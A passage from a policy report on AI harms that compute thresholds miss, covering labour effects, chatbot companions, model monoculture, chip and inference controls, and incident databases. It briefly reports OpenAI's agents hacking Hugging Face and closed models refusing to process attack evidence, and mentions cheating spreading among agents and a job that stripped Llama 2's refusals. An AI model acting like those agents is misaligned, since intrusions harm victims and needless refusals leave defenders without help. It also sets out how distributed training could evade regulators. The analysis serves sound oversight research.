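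This is a good reply to the claim that all humans would lose control, but it gives little reassurance to people who own nothing. They would depend on the state to tax the owners, even though the state would no longer need the labour of anyone else. *Token Taxes* therefore recommends taxing AI use now, before governments lose their reasons to do so.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, points out that people would still have the vote. Even if they lost their jobs, they could use it to regulate AI and redistribute its profits. But formal power can outlast real power. British laws still need the monarch's assent, though no monarch has refused it since 1708. However, British kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, so they are a poor example of losing power without noticing.

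Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks people would resist the loss of control. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe forces that speed it up but hardly any that slow it down. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Jedlička also considers a single worldwide outcome unlikely because countries differ. The European Union's job protections, for example, may lessen the disruption there.

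These points are strong for the next few years but weaker for a world in which AI can do nearly everything. The screenwriters won their rules by withholding work that the studios needed, while the textile workers, whose work the machines could do, achieved little that lasted. In the most plausible version of gradual disempowerment, most people probably lose bargaining power to a small number of owners and officials.

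### Can moderate harms add up to a collapse?

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes a different danger, which she calls accumulative risk, in which society breaks down instead of running smoothly without people. For this to happen, AI must first cause many moderate harms, such as manipulation, security breaches, surveillance and job losses. These harms must make one another worse and build up faster than society can repair them. A shock that a healthy society would survive must then cause a collapse from which the weakened society never recovers.

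Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and political deepfakes and other propaganda have destroyed public trust. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments struggle to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

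Such harms plausibly interact. Stolen personal data makes fraud more convincing, for example, and widespread fraud makes people distrust genuine messages. It is much harder to show that these harms would cause a permanent collapse, since civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more connected, and notes how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But a connected world can also repair a lot of damage. During the pandemic, scientists in several countries developed vaccines within a year, and most economies soon grew again.

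Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh's scenario, like that of Kulveit and colleagues, contains only forces that make things worse. That is a bit unfair, because Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries and asks when corrective forces could no longer contain the damage. But she doesn't estimate how strong those forces are or how much harm would make a society fragile. She answers the objection that nobody could predict such a complex process by saying that this is a reason to monitor it. That seems right, but without any threshold the theory is hard to refute. It is more useful as a reason to track different harms together than as a forecast.

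### Young workers in exposed jobs

Researchers can measure job losses better than the other parts of both arguments. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses across the economy. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in jobs highly exposed to AI, such as programming, was 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with employment in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

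The 19% is a gap relative to young workers in less exposed jobs, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. If employment of young people in less exposed jobs had grown from 100 to 110, a 19% gap would put the exposed group at about 89. According to *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the study, the gap was about 15% in July 2025 and grew mainly because companies hired fewer people, and less because of layoffs.

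冷眸 adds that AI has taken over searches, first drafts and simple tables, the low-risk tasks beginners used to learn on. If so, the harm is structural. Each company saves money by training fewer beginners and hopes to hire experienced people later, but if every company does this, there will be too few to hire.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, and the study doesn't prove that AI caused the gap. They give several reasons for caution: the gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and the pattern is stronger in their payroll data than in national surveys. The November 2025 version of the study found a 16% relative fall after accounting for changes that affected whole companies. In the newer data, results of this kind depend more on the choice of statistical model.

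*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no comparable sign of harm in the US government's household survey. In June, July and August 2026, unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either.

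Both results could be correct. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop, which lowers employment in exposed jobs without raising unemployment. This would still be a loss for the graduate, but a much smaller one than being out of work.

Studies also disagree about pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in 2025 that companies had adjusted mostly through employment rather than pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a white paper from the investment company Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people did with Claude. It found no detectable effect on employment, but real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7% lower in highly exposed occupations and 24.3% lower for service workers. The service-worker figure seems too large to be due to AI alone, since pay in many low-wage jobs rose unusually fast after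 the pandemic and then slowed.

### AI companions and personal advice

Many people also use AI for company. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT every day for four weeks. Those who used it more reported more loneliness, depended on it more and socialised less with other people.

This correlation doesn't show that chatbots make people lonely. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more, or something else, such as bullying or a move to a new city, could cause both loneliness and chatbot use. A chatbot might even relieve some loneliness while its heaviest users remained lonelier than other people. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign how heavily people use a chatbot. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of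 conversation, but let them choose how long to talk.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to rate whether 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude could distort users' view of reality, replace their moral judgement, or make them act against their own values. Severe cases of the most common problem, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Problems were more frequent when people discussed relationships or their lifestyle. Some users repeatedly asked for romantic messages and appeared to send them word for word.

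Even a rate of one in two thousand would mean 50,000 severe cases a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. But Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, since a transcript rarely shows what the user did afterwards. They found a few clear cases of actual harm, including people who regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them.

In conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, because the kind of people who gave ratings may also have changed. Users gave the moderate and severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trains its model to please users may make it worse for them, and a more careful competitor may lose customers.

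### When every lender uses the same model

Widespread use of one model can also cause harm, even if the model is at least as accurate as the alternatives. Goemans and colleagues call this danger monoculture, in which one or a few models dominate and their flaws appear everywhere.

Suppose ten lenders each reject 10% of creditworthy applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given creditworthy applicant is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model and follow its decisions, the chance is 10%. The table also gives the chance when only some of the lenders share a model.

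| Lenders sharing one model | Sound applicants whom all ten reject |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 billion |
| Five | 1 in 1 million |
| Nine | 1 in 100 |
| All ten | 1 in 10 |

Each lender makes the same number of mistakes in every row, so a regulator who tested the lenders one at a time would see no difference. To find the problem, the regulator would have to check whether the lenders reject the same people. The table also shows that a single independent lender reduces the number of people shut out by 90%.

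Real lenders have never been fully independent. Many rely on the same credit records, so a shared AI model would add less correlation than the example suggests. A shared model might also be more accurate. If it wrongly rejected only 5% of sound applicants, each lender would make half as many mistakes, but that 5% would still get no loan from anyone.

Buying models from different companies helps only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different developers.

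Goemans and colleagues also warn of cascading failures, in which one system's mistake causes mistakes in others. Trading agents that respond to one another's sales could turn a small fall in prices into a crash. Cheating can similarly spread from one agent to its neighbours.

### What would limits on compute change?

Limits on training compute could slow the arrival of models that can do more kinds of work, giving people time to retrain and governments time to pass laws. Davidson argues that society can respond to gradual problems as they appear, but it can take a long time to establish that there is a problem. In the dispute over young workers, researchers have followed the employment gap for a year and still can't say how much of it AI caused.

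Limits on chips could also restrict the total amount of AI in use. An office agent the size of Kimi K3 that processed 10 million tokens a day would need about a quarter of an A100 running at 30% of its peak speed. Ten million such agents would need about 2.5 million of these chips, so a shortage could slow the automation of office work. An AI companion needs much less computing power, and one chip could serve about 200 people if each exchanged 200,000 tokens a day. A chip shortage would also raise prices for hospitals and schools, whose use of AI nobody wants to prevent.

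Models already in use are capable enough to cause many of these harms. The gap for young workers had reached 15% by July 2025, so if AI caused it, the models available by then were capable enough to do so. Companies are still finding new uses for existing models, and a freeze on training wouldn't stop them. A lender's model can be small enough to train on an ordinary office computer.

Kasirzadeh favors keeping central control of advanced AI development to prevent a sudden catastrophe, but wants a network of sector regulators to deal with accumulating harms. These regulators would share data to watch for system-wide risks, as financial regulators do for the banking system. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly focuses much of its response on managing how society uses AI and making sure people can still meet their basic needs.

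Much of the relevant law already exists. Labour law can require employers to consult their staff before automating work, and governments can pay for training places that companies no longer offer. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* favours targeted measures that can change over time, since AI will affect some workers much more than others. That fits the evidence, which suggests that AI affects young people in certain jobs more than the workforce as a whole.

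Competition authorities can stop one supplier from shutting out its rivals, which would help preserve some variety among models. But they don't normally check whether customers of the same supplier make the same mistakes, so financial regulators would have to do that. American lenders must already tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, which helps people challenge errors but doesn't help them find another lender.

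Consumer law prohibits deceptive practices, which could include a companion chatbot that pretends to be human. Child-protection rules can go further. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. These duties apply whether the chatbot is built on a small open-weight model or a frontier model.

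## Can compute controls be extended to close these gaps?

Compute rules could go much further than they do now. Governments could deny chips to developers who publish model weights, ban training above a much lower compute limit, or regulate inference as well as training. Each measure would address some harms that today's thresholds miss, but would also reduce privacy or restrict some lawful use. Laws can also address AI harms without relying on compute, as California's law on companion chatbots does.

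### Chip controls on developers who publish weights

Nobody can recall published weights, but a developer first has to train the model, usually on a cluster that a government could find. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if they target the right chokepoints. The weights are a poor chokepoint. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department created an export category for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* explains that open-weight models fall outside this category because nobody can contain them after publication, and that the department isn't enforcing it.

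Chips are a better chokepoint, because a developer needs them before there is anything to publish. But training a strong open model may not take very many. Epoch AI's estimate of Kimi K2.5's training compute implies that Moonshot could have trained the model in three months on about 2,500 H100s running at 30% of their peak speed. At $25,000 each, those chips would cost around $60 million. Controls would have to be very tight to prevent a purchase of that size. Controls probably affect research more than final training runs, since AI companies use most of their compute for experiments.

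Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that China's best AI chips are falling further behind America's, largely because of export controls. A commentary in Lawfare draws the opposite lesson, because Chinese models caught up during three years of tightening restrictions. Both can be right, since Feith is talking about chips and the commentary about models. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power, but adds that DeepSeek still used better memory management and synthetic training data to release a strong model much more cheaply than its American competitors.

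This was not a good test of strict controls. Washington has since allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, which helps Chinese developers make up for their shortage in the short term, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026). ComplexDiscovery reports that the banned chips the White House accused Moonshot of using were GB300s, accessed through infrastructure in Thailand. If the accusation is true, Kimi K3 shows that developers can evade the controls, but not what tighter controls would achieve. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best public closed models on release, and that gap already includes any delay the controls caused.

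Governments could try to stop people from getting around compute controls. According to Chatham House, the Chip Security Act, which was still before Congress in April 2026, would make companies verify that AI chips stay where they are allowed to be. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* says that export controls have also expanded to remote cloud services, which give foreign users computing power without moving a chip across a border. International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* points out that the US government's complaint about K3 concerned smuggled chips and fraudulent access, not open weights. Better enforcement against smuggling and fraudulent access wouldn't require any new rule on publishing model weights.

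Chip controls are an imprecise way to limit open models because they slow everything a company makes, including harmless models. They may even encourage publication, because a company without enough chips to serve foreign customers can let others run its model. A safety test before release would be more precise. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), Anthropic wants such tests for sufficiently powerful open models, along with tighter chip controls and action against large-scale copying. The law firm warns that restrictions may favour large AI companies, of which Anthropic is one.

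Delaying open models also hurts defenders. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the company used a Chinese open model to help contain the attack, because leading American closed models refused to process the evidence. An American rule on releases wouldn't bind Chinese developers, and Beijing hasn't settled its own policy. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping called for openness and for security and control in the same July 2026 speech.

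### A training limit of 10^24 FLOP

In 2025 Scher and several colleagues proposed an international agreement that would ban pre-training above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, and fine-tuning above 10^23 FLOP. Developers could still train with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP under monitoring. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Rahman (2026) summarises these terms in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*

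Barnett builds on this plan. Governments would gather the larger clusters into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that makes training more efficient or easier to spread over many sites. People could keep using existing models.

The table shows how the limits would have treated some earlier models if they had applied at the time.

| Training job | FLOP | Treatment |
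|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Banned |
| Evo 2 (genomes) | 2.2 × 10^24 | Banned, unless exempt |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 × 10^23 | Monitored |
| Stable Diffusion, first version | 5 × 10^22 | Monitored |
| GPT-J, used for WormGPT | 1.5 × 10^22 | Monitored |
| F5-TTS (cloned voices) | 5 × 10^20 | Not covered |
| Removing Llama 2's refusals | 3 × 10^20 | Not covered |

A feasible compute rule could apply at much lower levels of compute than today's rules do. But monitoring wouldn't necessarily have stopped anyone from publishing Stable Diffusion, since training it would have been legal.

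The ban would stop nearly all progress in large general models, including progress that helps doctors and programmers. Barnett would permit some training in narrow, safe fields, but it isn't clear that a genome model like Evo 2 would qualify. The research restrictions would be even more intrusive. Barnett suggests tracking AI researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work, which goes far beyond inspecting machines.

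### Why Barnett wants to act before a dangerous model exists

A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A government therefore has to watch only the large clusters until someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, after which it has to watch every cluster that could run the model.

Ordering the developer to delete the model wouldn't solve this. Training puts copies of the weights on many chips and saves intermediate versions, and the developer could keep one more easily than an outsider could steal one. A model that can do AI research could also find more efficient training methods through inference alone, so restrictions on human researchers would achieve much less. METR's estimate that AI caused most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic suggests that this has already begun.

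Barnett sorts 15 developments by how easily governments could reverse them. The political influence of AI companies could decline again. The spread of chips would be difficult to reverse, and it would be almost impossible to undo better training methods or the existence of a dangerous model. Nobody can say in advance how many untracked chips are too many, or what abilities a model will have once it is trained. Barnett concludes that governments should act early instead of waiting for a clear warning.

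This is a strong argument for preparations that cost little, such as recording who owns large numbers of chips or developing ways to tell training from inference. Barnett would also limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage them to rent from large cloud companies. Chips would stay easy to track, but small buyers would depend on those companies and their privacy rules.

The argument is weaker as a case for banning training now, because the same uncertainty would justify a ban at almost any level of capability. Barnett's recommendations would preserve the option of a halt without imposing one.

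### Training spread over many small clusters

Developers put their chips in one place because the chips must exchange data constantly during training. A newer family of methods, DiLoCo, greatly reduces this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps on its own data, then sends the other sites a compressed record of how its weights have changed. The sites average these changes, update their copies and continue training.

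For a model with 160 billion parameters, the changes would take up 320 GB at 16 bits per weight. Compressing them 150-fold would leave about 2.1 GB, which an ordinary 100-megabit-per-second internet connection can send in three minutes.

In May 2026 Rahman simulated a wealthy developer who uses this method to hide from a regulator. No cluster exceeds the 16-H100 limit, each has a 100-megabit connection, and training can last about two years. Rahman calculates the result in two stages:

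effective compute = operations performed × η

quality-adjusted compute = effective compute × χ

The factor η covers losses from training copies of the model separately. These losses arise mainly because the copies drift in different directions and averaging them wastes some of the progress. The factor χ covers losses from limited memory. A small cluster can't hold a very large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one for longer than is efficient.

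| Target | Clusters | Hardware cost | Effective compute | Quality-adjusted compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4 | 101 | $91 million | 2.1 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 625 | $441 million | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Limit of 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The 101 clusters match GPT-4's training compute, but the resulting model would be only as good as one trained efficiently at a single site with about 37% of that compute. That is still a lot with current methods, since Kimi K2.5 took only 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Even the $3.8 billion network ends up with a fifth of 10^26 FLOP after both adjustments, so the table doesn't really support Rahman's conclusion that hidden clusters could produce models as capable as today's frontier. It does show that someone could easily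 exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

The larger results depend on extrapolating far beyond existing experiments. The largest real training run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Most of the efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, and Rahman applies them to up to 250 times more copies. The simulation also assumes that the developer has enough fresh text and can keep the run secret for two years. A six-month run would be easier to hide, and the 101 clusters would still reach about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the proposed limit.

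Spreading out the chips costs about three times as much as putting them in one place, at least for a target of 10^25 FLOP, so a developer with nothing to hide has little reason to do it. Dispersal matters less for today's thresholds, which count a developer's compute wherever the chips are, and a company that sells its model openly would have trouble hiding that it had trained one. Secret training is a much bigger problem for a ban than for these thresholds.

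### How to find hidden clusters

Rahman thinks monitoring internet traffic would achieve little, because the data is encrypted and each site can run on less than 40 megabits per second, far below the average American household connection. Rahman considers informants more promising. Hundreds of sites need buyers, installers and repair staff, any of whom might report the project for a reward. The US financial regulator already pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. Rahman expects such rewards to work well against private groups but poorly against states, whose employees are hard for a foreign programme to reach.

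A register of chips with built-in location checks would help against both, though it would miss most chips already sold, which a developer could combine with newer ones in the same training run. Rahman also recommends inspections at short notice. The United States and Russia carried out 18 a year at each other's nuclear sites from 2011 to 2022, but inspections for AI would have to include military data centres.

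Rahman's most original proposal is to require registration of clusters with more than 1,280 GB of memory on their AI chips, as much as 16 H100s have. Existing and proposed rules define a cluster by its speed, but 50 older A100s are slightly slower than 16 H100s and have over three times as much memory, so they can train a larger model. With the memory limit, a hidden developer would need about five times as many clusters to train a model of the same quality, and reaching 10^25 FLOP would cost about 50% more. The limit would also cover any cluster that holds Kimi K3 entirely on its chips, since the weights take up 1,400 GB.

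Rahman calls the burden small because a standard server has 640 GB of memory, but that is true only of older servers. Newer NVIDIA chips have 192 GB each by Rahman's figures, so a server with eight of them has 1,536 GB and would exceed the limits on both memory and speed. Many universities and medium-sized companies would have to register even a single machine, and more would have to as chips improve.

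### Customer checks and meters on chips

Cloud companies could do some of this monitoring with their billing records, which show how many chips a customer used and for how long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which rates 20 ways of governing AI through hardware, lists this one as available now. Software has recognised AI training from similar data with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work.

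Ansari expects that cloud companies could check customers' identity and purpose without fundamental research. The main weakness is that a customer can split the work among several companies, though this matters less for very large jobs. Someone who divided Kimi K2.5's training among ten providers would still have used about 250 H100s at each for three months. The job that removed Llama 2's refusals was about a twenty-thousandth the size of Kimi K2.5's full training run, so no sensible chip-hour limit would flag it.

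The loss of privacy could be fairly small. In one proposal that Ansari describes, providers count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at a set fraction of the legal threshold, without looking at the data or code. To catch a job split among providers, though, they would have to share their counts with one another or with a regulator.

Meters on the chips would also cover machines outside the cloud. A meter would count operations and could stop the chip once it had used a licensed amount. In one design, the extra circuits would occupy less than 1% of an H100. The H100 already has counters for its engineers, but they aren't built to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Even if training efficiency improved only 3× a year, a given capability would by then need over 400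 times less compute. Meters may therefore arrive too late to enforce a limit chosen today. Ansari also finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the furthest from ready.

### Rules for inference

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) applies the same method to inference and finds that the technology needed for 15 of 20 mechanisms is already in commercial use. Large AI services count tokens, identify customers, limit request rates, filter answers, control which tools an agent may use and suspend accounts. A regulator could require all of this from hosted services fairly soon, including those that run open-weight models.

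Limits on request speed need to be paired with checks on who gets faster service. Anthropic's lowest usage tier allows 50 requests a minute, while a much higher tier allows 4,000, or about 67 a second. The spies who used Claude in 2025 made several requests a second, which would have exceeded the lower limit but not the higher one.

Proving that a service runs the model it claims to run is harder. One method uses a sealed part of the chip that produces a signed record of the software running inside it. Ansari thinks AI services could offer this within two or three years. Another method attaches a mathematical proof to each answer, but it is still much too slow for large models.

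Ansari also rates 13 of the 20 mechanisms as adequate against a user with few resources, but only three as adequate against a user with the resources of a state. None is rated adequate against a state that runs the AI service itself, because the state can falsify the service's records. When someone runs an open-weight model on a private machine, there is no provider to keep records or filter answers, and Ansari sees no alternative in that case to controls on the hardware.

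Rules for inference also intrude on more people's privacy than rules for training. A record of a training run reveals what a company is doing, while chatbot requests can reveal a person's illness, debts or politics. Counting tokens reveals much less about users than reading their requests, but it wouldn't have exposed the dating-app fraud.

### What a small cluster can do

Different harms require vastly different amounts of inference. Suppose somebody has a cluster with enough memory to run Kimi K3 that is as fast as 16 H100s, just small enough to avoid registration under the Scher proposal. At 30% of its peak speed, it could process about 23,000 tokens a second across many simultaneous requests.

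| Use | Tokens | Computing needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ten dangerous answers | 100,000 | About 4 seconds of one cluster's capacity |
| One very long hacking attempt | 50 million | 37 minutes of one cluster's capacity |
| 200 office agents | 2 billion a day | One cluster |
| 10 million office agents | 100 trillion a day | 50,000 clusters |

A limit on inference could restrict mass automation or mass surveillance, because nobody could hide 50,000 clusters. It could not prevent a few dangerous answers unless it covered almost every machine able to run the model. Hacking is an intermediate case, since one unregistered cluster could make nearly 40 very long attempts a day.

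### Which gaps would narrow

Hosted services are the easiest gap to narrow, because companies already have most of the tools and a government would mainly have to require companies to use them. Customer checks would make it harder to train a large model in secret or to get around chip controls through a foreign cloud. Both measures seem worth having even if governments never agree on a limit for training.

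Chip controls can probably delay the next strong open-weight models, though nobody can yet say by how many months. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would cover many more models, including the largest biological ones, but it would be hard to justify unless governments expect a catastrophe from further training. It would also require inspections that the United States and China show little sign of accepting.

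No version of these controls would remove the models people already have. The controls also would not reach fine-tuning on one graphics card, voice cloning, deepfake add-on files or the guidance software in a cheap drone, because these take no more computing than ordinary lawful work.

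## Which other measures reach these risks, and how well do they work?

Before choosing measures that don't target computing power, a government needs to know where AI does harm. The main public evidence is in databases of AI incidents, which editors and software compile mostly from news reports. The OECD's monitor listed about 19,000 entries in November 2026, including hazards, which could have caused harm but didn't. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) screened the OECD's entries for actual harm, added two other databases and merged duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents since 2016.

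### What the incident records show

Much of the recorded harm involves media generators and ordinary crime. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database. Systems that generate video, voices or images account for around half of the reported incidents. According to the Repository, people caused about half of all incidents on purpose, and the largest category is malicious use, mostly fraud and targeted manipulation.

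Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 148 incidents that the AIID added between May and July 2026.

| Type of incident | Number |
|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 |
| Political manipulation | 25 |
| Invented citations and other errors in formal records | 19 |
| Robotaxis, robots and other physical systems | 18 |
| Sexual images | 12 |
| Other misuse of synthetic media, and privacy | 12 |
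| Chatbots linked to self-harm, delusions or violence | 11 |
| AI agents and cyberattacks | 11 |
| Police, military and other institutional decisions | 8 |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 |

Atherton warns against reading these numbers as frequencies. For example, 14 of the 25 political incidents concern Kosovo, because Atherton searched local news there for cases that foreign media had missed. Seven submitters had also supplied over 70% of the database's incidents, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025).

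### What the records miss

Slow harms rarely make the news because they seldom involve a specific event. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) cites growing dependence on a chatbot and subtle persuasion as examples. Job losses are also nearly absent from incident data. In an earlier version of its tracker, the MIT AI Risk Repository found no more than three social, economic or environmental incidents in any year.

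Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, show how misleading incident counts can be. In the OECD's American records, they found one case of suicide linked to a chatbot in 2024 and three cases of suicide or other serious violence or self-harm in 2025. They estimated that chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in 2.4 million conversations with American users in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

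Most of those conversations presumably didn't end in injury, and the estimate applies OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbot. By that estimate, the number of conversations about suicide or self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million, while the share that went badly fell from 60% to 33%. Chatbots became safer per conversation, but the total number of bad conversations still grew. Counting news reports can't distinguish these two trends.

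The records are also a poor guide to which models cause harm. The main AIID fields listed in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) cover the alleged developer, the deployer and the people harmed, but not the model. Reports about chatbots usually name the product, most often ChatGPT, because the user knew what it was, but the victim of a cloned voice hears only the audio, which doesn't identify the model. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) notes that the makers of deepfakes are often anonymous. So nobody can calculate what share of recorded harm came from models below a compute threshold, though it's probably large, given how little compute voice cloning and deepfakes need.

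Severity is hard to judge too. Two experts rated the same ten incidents for the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Incident records can't rule out rare catastrophes. If a catastrophe had a 5% chance of happening each year, there would still be about a 60% chance of finding none in ten years of records. Most of those years also came before today's models existed.

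### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps by which an AI capability leads to harm. A developer creates the capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Compute controls and safeguards act on the first two steps. The paper uses "adaptation" to mean measures that act on the later steps by avoiding the dangerous use, defending against the initial harm or remedying the wider effects.

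Suppose a criminal uses an AI agent to find unknown flaws in the software that runs a city's water pumps, break in, and stop the pumps. Homes and hospitals then run out of water.

To avoid the attack, police can cooperate across borders so that criminals expect punishment, and the water company can take its control systems off the public internet. To defend against it, the software's maker can use a similar AI agent to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them, and the water company can install the fixes. The company can also separate its office network from its pumps, so that one stolen password doesn't give access to both. To remedy the effects, the city can store water, keep the pumps usable by hand and practise restarting the system.

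The effects of these measures multiply. If criminals attempted 100 attacks a year, 20% succeeded and each success cost $1 million, the expected annual loss would be $20 million. Halving the attempts, the success rate and the cost of each success would reduce it to $2.5 million. That assumes the measures work independently and that deterred criminals don't attack a weaker city instead.

These measures work whether the attacker uses a frontier model, a small open-weight model or no AI at all. They also give governments another reason to keep some compute rules. Bernardi and colleagues point out that a register of large training runs can show in advance where new capabilities are likely to appear, which gives everyone else more time to prepare.

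### Is the adaptation buffer long enough?

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, policy researcher Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for what Heim and Pilz call the critical period, the time before a new capability spreads. Toner thinks governments should use this time well instead of trying to stop the spread forever. If a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil naturally contains a little uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* similarly argues that nuclear controls were costly but at least somewhat enforceable, because the weapons depend on enriched uranium.

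Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay wide release, for instance by keeping new models private for a while. Researchers can also get better at forecasting dangerous capabilities, so that preparation starts earlier. Kembery wants more attention to the security of algorithms and data, which could also slow the spread.

How quickly organisations repair their software determines whether the four-to-seven-month gap that AISI measured for hacking is long enough. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* looked at flaws that attackers were already exploiting and that had a fix available. Organisations took about 55 days to fix half of them, and about 8% were still unfixed after a year.

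Before customers can install a fix, the software maker has to write it, and security researchers commonly give the maker 90 days to do so before they publish the flaw. If defenders find a flaw on the first day of the buffer and the maker uses all 90 days, a four-month buffer leaves customers about a month to install the fix. At Verizon's pace, more than half of the flaws would still be unpatched after that month. A seven-month buffer leaves about four months, which is enough for most organisations but not for the slowest.

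Real conditions may be worse. Defenders won't find every flaw on the first day, some old equipment never gets a fix, and attackers can work out a flaw from the fix itself, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. AI can help makers write fixes faster, but a hospital still has to test each one and take machines out of service to install it. Vetted access gives defenders an earlier start. Toner warns that a new technique could suddenly make models that everyone already has much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

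Toner thinks the buffer has already begun in biology for models that help novices make known pathogens. Besides DNA screening, Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and developing vaccines that work against many strains. These measures would also help in a natural pandemic, so they're worth paying for even if the danger from AI turns out to be smaller than feared.

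### Rules beyond the model

Goemans and colleagues would keep rules for individual models but add four other layers.

| Layer | Who has duties | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Companies that build products on a model | Testing a coding agent that is far more capable than its base model | Hard to pick the few risky products out of a huge number |
| Entity | Companies that develop or deploy AI | Internal channels for reporting risks, and a safety committee | Little effect on open-weight models or scattered developers |
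| Agent | Those who build and run AI agents | Limits on access, and an identity number for each agent | Few good tests of how agents behave together |
| Cloud | Companies that rent out computing | Customer checks and monitoring for unusual use | Privacy law, cost and unproven technology |

Most products built on a model don't make it more dangerous, so Goemans and colleagues see little point in putting frontier safety duties on a language-learning app. Consumer, data protection and product liability law already covers many of these products. Goemans and colleagues suggest that cloud companies combine weak signals. If a classifier flags possible misuse and the customer's computing use suddenly jumps, the company could inspect a small part of the logs, unless the customer is verified and the work fits what the company knows about them. They doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would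 be legally and commercially viable.

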